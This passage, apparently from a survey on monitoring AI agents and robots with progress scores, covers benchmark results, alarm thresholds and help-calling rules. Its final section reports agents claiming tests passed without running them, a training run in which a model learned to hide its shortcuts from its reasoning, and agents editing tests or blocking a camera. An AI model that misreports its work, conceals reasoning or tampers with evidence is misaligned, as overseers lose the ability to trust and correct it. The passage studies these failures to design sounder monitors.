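| Benchmark | Most likely output | Average of the eight | Chosen by ThinkPRM-14B | Chosen by progress advantage | At least one of eight succeeded |
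|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv4-MT (software functions) | 19.0 / 42.5 | 17.5 / 38.5 | 19.0 / 40.0 | 19.0 / 42.5 | 22.0 / 48.0 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 32.0 / 21.0 | 41.6 / 26.4 | 43.0 / 33.0 | 45.0 / 42.0 | 53.0 / 49.0 |
| AgentDojo (general tool use) | 48.5 / 94.8 | 38.8 / 89.0 | 44.3 / 88.7 | 43.3 / 91.8 | 48.5 / 94.8 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 34.0 / 60.0 | 34.5 / 64.8 | 28.0 / 58.0 | 48.0 / 72.0 | 58.0 / 78.0 |

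Choosing by progress advantage beat the average attempt in all eight cases. But on two of the four benchmarks, choosing among eight attempts did no better than making one attempt with the model's most likely output. On the airline tasks, choosing with ThinkPRM-14B was worse than choosing at random. There were only 50 airline tasks, so each one counts for two percentage points. A simple measure of the model's confidence also reached 72% with Qwen.

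Oh and colleagues then used the score to predict whether a run would succeed. On the airline tasks, its AUROC ranged from 0.720 to 0.865 across four models, and it beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge for three of them. On 114 retail tasks, it ranged from 0.664 to 0.715, while Sonnet scored between 0.852 and 0.899 for three of the four models. The score can therefore supplement a strong judge, but it would be a poor replacement for one on the retail tasks.

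The scorer can be a different model from the agent. When the two versions of Gemma4-4B scored airline runs by Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B, the AUROCs were 0.754 and 0.727. An overseer could therefore use this method on an agent whose internal probabilities are secret, as long as the record of its run is available.

The team located failures by treating the lowest-scoring step as the decisive error. On the hand-built systems in Who & When, a collection of failed runs by multi-agent systems, this method did nearly as well as a specially trained model. The task was hard for every method they tried.

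A controlled test shows how much the choice of reference matters. A 3-billion-parameter model was trained on two puzzle games, so the true reference was known, and the score was used to select from 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. In Sokoban, where every move has a predictable effect, selection with the true reference found a successful attempt for every puzzle. With an earlier base model as the reference, selection beat a random choice by only 4.1 points. A reference made by averaging the weights of the base and final models recovered about 60% of the difference. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, all three references gave similar gains and remained far below the best possible choice, because a score that rates decisions cannot identify which good decisions happened to be lucky.

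### Setting an alarm threshold

An alarm has to work from an unfinished run, and it needs a threshold. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure monitor for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. At each step, a small network takes the model's internal features and returns a failure score. The network learns from runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong. It adds less than a millisecond per step.

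The threshold comes from successful runs. In a simple version of the method, suppose a developer has 100 of them and wants an alarm on at most 5% of future successes:

1. Record the failure score throughout each successful run.
2. Keep the highest score from each run.
3. Sort these 100 peaks from lowest to highest.
4. Set the threshold at the 96th, and sound the alarm whenever a new run exceeds it.

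The rank is 0.95 × (100 + 1) = 95.95, rounded up to 96. If a new successful run happens under the same conditions as the 100, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined order. Only the top five places trigger the alarm, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/101, or just under 5%. With fewer than 19 successful runs, even the highest recorded peak is too low to guarantee a false-alarm chance of 5% or less.

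*SAFE* uses functional conformal prediction, a more elaborate version in which the threshold changes during the run because normal failure scores also change. The same approach works for a progress estimator if the developer uses, for example, the largest fall in progress so far as the failure score.

This calibration limits false alarms on similar successful runs but not missed failures, because it uses no failed runs. If the scores were random numbers, the alarm would still meet its 5% false-alarm target but would miss about 95% of failures.

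The share of alarms that are correct depends on how often runs fail, so a 5% false-alarm rate does not mean that 95% of alarms are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs fail and the monitor catches 60 of them. It also raises about 45 false alarms among the 900 successful runs, so about 57% of its alarms are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs fail and it catches six, about 11% are correct. In the first case, the monitor also misses 40 failures, so using it to replace a person who caught every failure would make supervision less safe.

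The guarantee also weakens on new tasks. On tasks left out of training and calibration, SAFE's false-alarm rate exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks. Its average AUROC on such tasks was 0.77 to 0.78 in simulation, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative, but no method exceeded 0.64 on a real robot. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on SAFE for conditions that differ from the calibration runs. *FailureSpot* (2026) similarly calibrates its threshold on successful runs, and also tests whether it classifies each moment of a run correctly.

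Elapsed time can also distort these tests. In LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, a run stops when the robot succeeds and otherwise continues to the time limit, so a monitor that only counted seconds could separate successes from failures perfectly. To prevent this, the SAFE experiments measured AUROC at the same point in every run of a task.

### Accepting fewer successes

When a wrong acceptance costs more than a wrong rejection, the developer can demand a higher score. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, do this when they select practice runs for a robot. A learned simulator generates videos of the robot attempting a task, and a vision-language model answers whether each attempt succeeded. An attempt counts as a success only if

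probability of "yes" > α

The robot's policy then learns to imitate the accepted attempts, including any failures accepted by mistake. It never receives the probability as a reward.

The following invented numbers show the trade-off for 500 attempts, of which 150 really succeed.

| Threshold | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Share of accepted runs that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 135 | 70 | 34% |
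| Strict | 75 | 7 | 9% |

Guo and colleagues report that their threshold substantially reduced false acceptances. After two rounds, the robot's success rate had risen by 39.2 percentage points, 11.6 of which came from the simulated runs. Losing 60 good runs matters little when a simulator can generate more, but it would matter more if each run were a customer's request and staff had to handle every rejection.

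A higher threshold helps only if failures score lower than successes. Robometer gave wrong-drawer runs almost the same scores as successes, so any threshold strict enough to reject most of those runs would also have rejected most successes. The judge also depends on the video, and no threshold on its answer can correct a video that convincingly shows the wrong outcome. When Guo and colleagues trained their simulator further on expert demonstrations alone, it showed a success in 11 of 20 cases where the real robot had failed. After they added the robot's own runs, including failures, it showed a false success only once.

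### Calling a person

Robots that ask for help predate general progress estimators. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) had a robot call a supervisor when its situation was unfamiliar or its chance of success looked low. Such methods usually need new training or calibration for each task, and often after each change to the policy.

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) instead applies two rules to Robometer's progress score. The first is for sudden losses, such as a dropped object. It triggers if the scores tend to fall over a short window and the total fall exceeds a minimum. The minimum is necessary because a steady but tiny fall, such as 0.62, 0.61, 0.60, 0.59, probably means nothing. The second rule is for a robot that is stuck, such as one that keeps missing an object. It triggers if the scores show too little upward trend over a longer window.

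When either rule triggers, an expert takes over and completes or corrects the movement. The policy later learns from the expert's actions, not from Robometer's score. An unnecessary call wastes the expert's time but still produces a valid demonstration. A missed failure is worse because it produces no correction, so the policy may keep making the same mistake.

On four LIBERO tasks, the method reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that trigger a call and the share of successes that don't, so it doesn't depend on how early the calls come. Failed runs last longer than successful ones in this simulator, and some calls may have come after a successful run would have ended. Li and colleagues therefore also measured when the calls came, and their method matched or beat the alternatives overall. One group of settings, chosen on several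 tasks together, worked on other tasks with no loss of accuracy and only slightly later calls. The same settings worked on four real-robot tasks with a different policy, where the method beat the alternatives in most comparisons.

### Detours, wrong ends and missing views

Both of these rules assume that trouble makes progress fall or stop. A necessary detour breaks this assumption, such as fetching the key to a locked door or pulling back to get a better grip. Liang and colleagues point out that the estimate during a detour depends on how the estimator learned. An estimator that compares the scene with a picture of the goal may record a setback, while one trained on elapsed time may record progress whether or not the new grip is useful. An estimator that first lists the remaining steps can handle the movement correctly if the list includes it.

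Calibration can reduce these false alarms, but it can also make the alarm miss real failures. Suppose 10 of the 100 successful runs include a detour on which progress falls by 0.3, and the others never fall that far. The 96th smallest fall is then 0.3, so the alarm ignores every fall up to that size, including a fall of 0.25 in a failed run. Delaying the alarm has a similar drawback, since the extra time that lets a robot recover from a detour also lets a failing robot do damage.

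A run that moves steadily towards the wrong result, like the one that ended with a product in the wrong basket, triggers no alarm. Listing the steps first does not help if the list is wrong. Liang and colleagues note that the estimator then returns a smooth score for the wrong procedure. Catching these failures requires checking the requirement itself, such as which basket the product is in, before any irreversible step.

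If the camera cannot see the basket, neither a high nor a low score is justified. The estimator should be able to abstain when the image doesn't show enough to score. None of the evaluators that Liang and colleagues tested abstained, although their survey mentions one model, ProgressLM, that can return "unanswerable".

When a monitor abstains, the system should treat the result as neither a pass nor a failure. If it treats "cannot judge" as a pass, it approves the runs it has the least evidence about. If it treats "cannot judge" as a failure, the agent may repeat something that worked. For example, suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection drops before confirmation arrives. A low progress score might prompt the agent to pay again, and a high one might let it report success when no money has moved. The system should instead pause irreversible actions and look for better evidence,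 such as another camera view or the bank's records, and call a person if there is none. Developers also need to count abstentions, because a monitor that always abstains makes no errors but leaves all the work to people.

### The agent's own account

A monitor can use evidence from the environment, the policy's internal features, or what the agent writes about its work. Internal features can reveal a failure before it is visible in the scene, but Liang and colleagues note that monitors that use them have to be refitted for each policy. The agent's text is easy to collect and often informative, but the agent can write that all tests passed without running them, and a scorer that relies on that statement will overestimate its progress.

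This is a problem even without training. A judge that picks the best of eight attempts from their final messages may rank a false claim of success above an honest admission of failure, as the judges on τ²-bench did.

Training can then change the reports themselves. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

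*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. A monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement as the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, and the penalty was not a progress score. But a progress estimator that reads an agent's reasoning would create a similar incentive if its scores were used in training, because the agent could raise its score by leaving out bad news.

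Developers commonly have one AI agent review another's actions and reasoning text. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

Checking evidence from the world helps only if the agent cannot change that evidence. An agent with access to the tests can edit them, and the agent in one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments learned to block a camera with a box. For a software repair, the monitor can copy the changed files to a clean environment and run tests that the agent could not edit. For an office task, it can read the server's log of account changes, which would show that the administrator's account had been renamed even if the agent didn't mention it.
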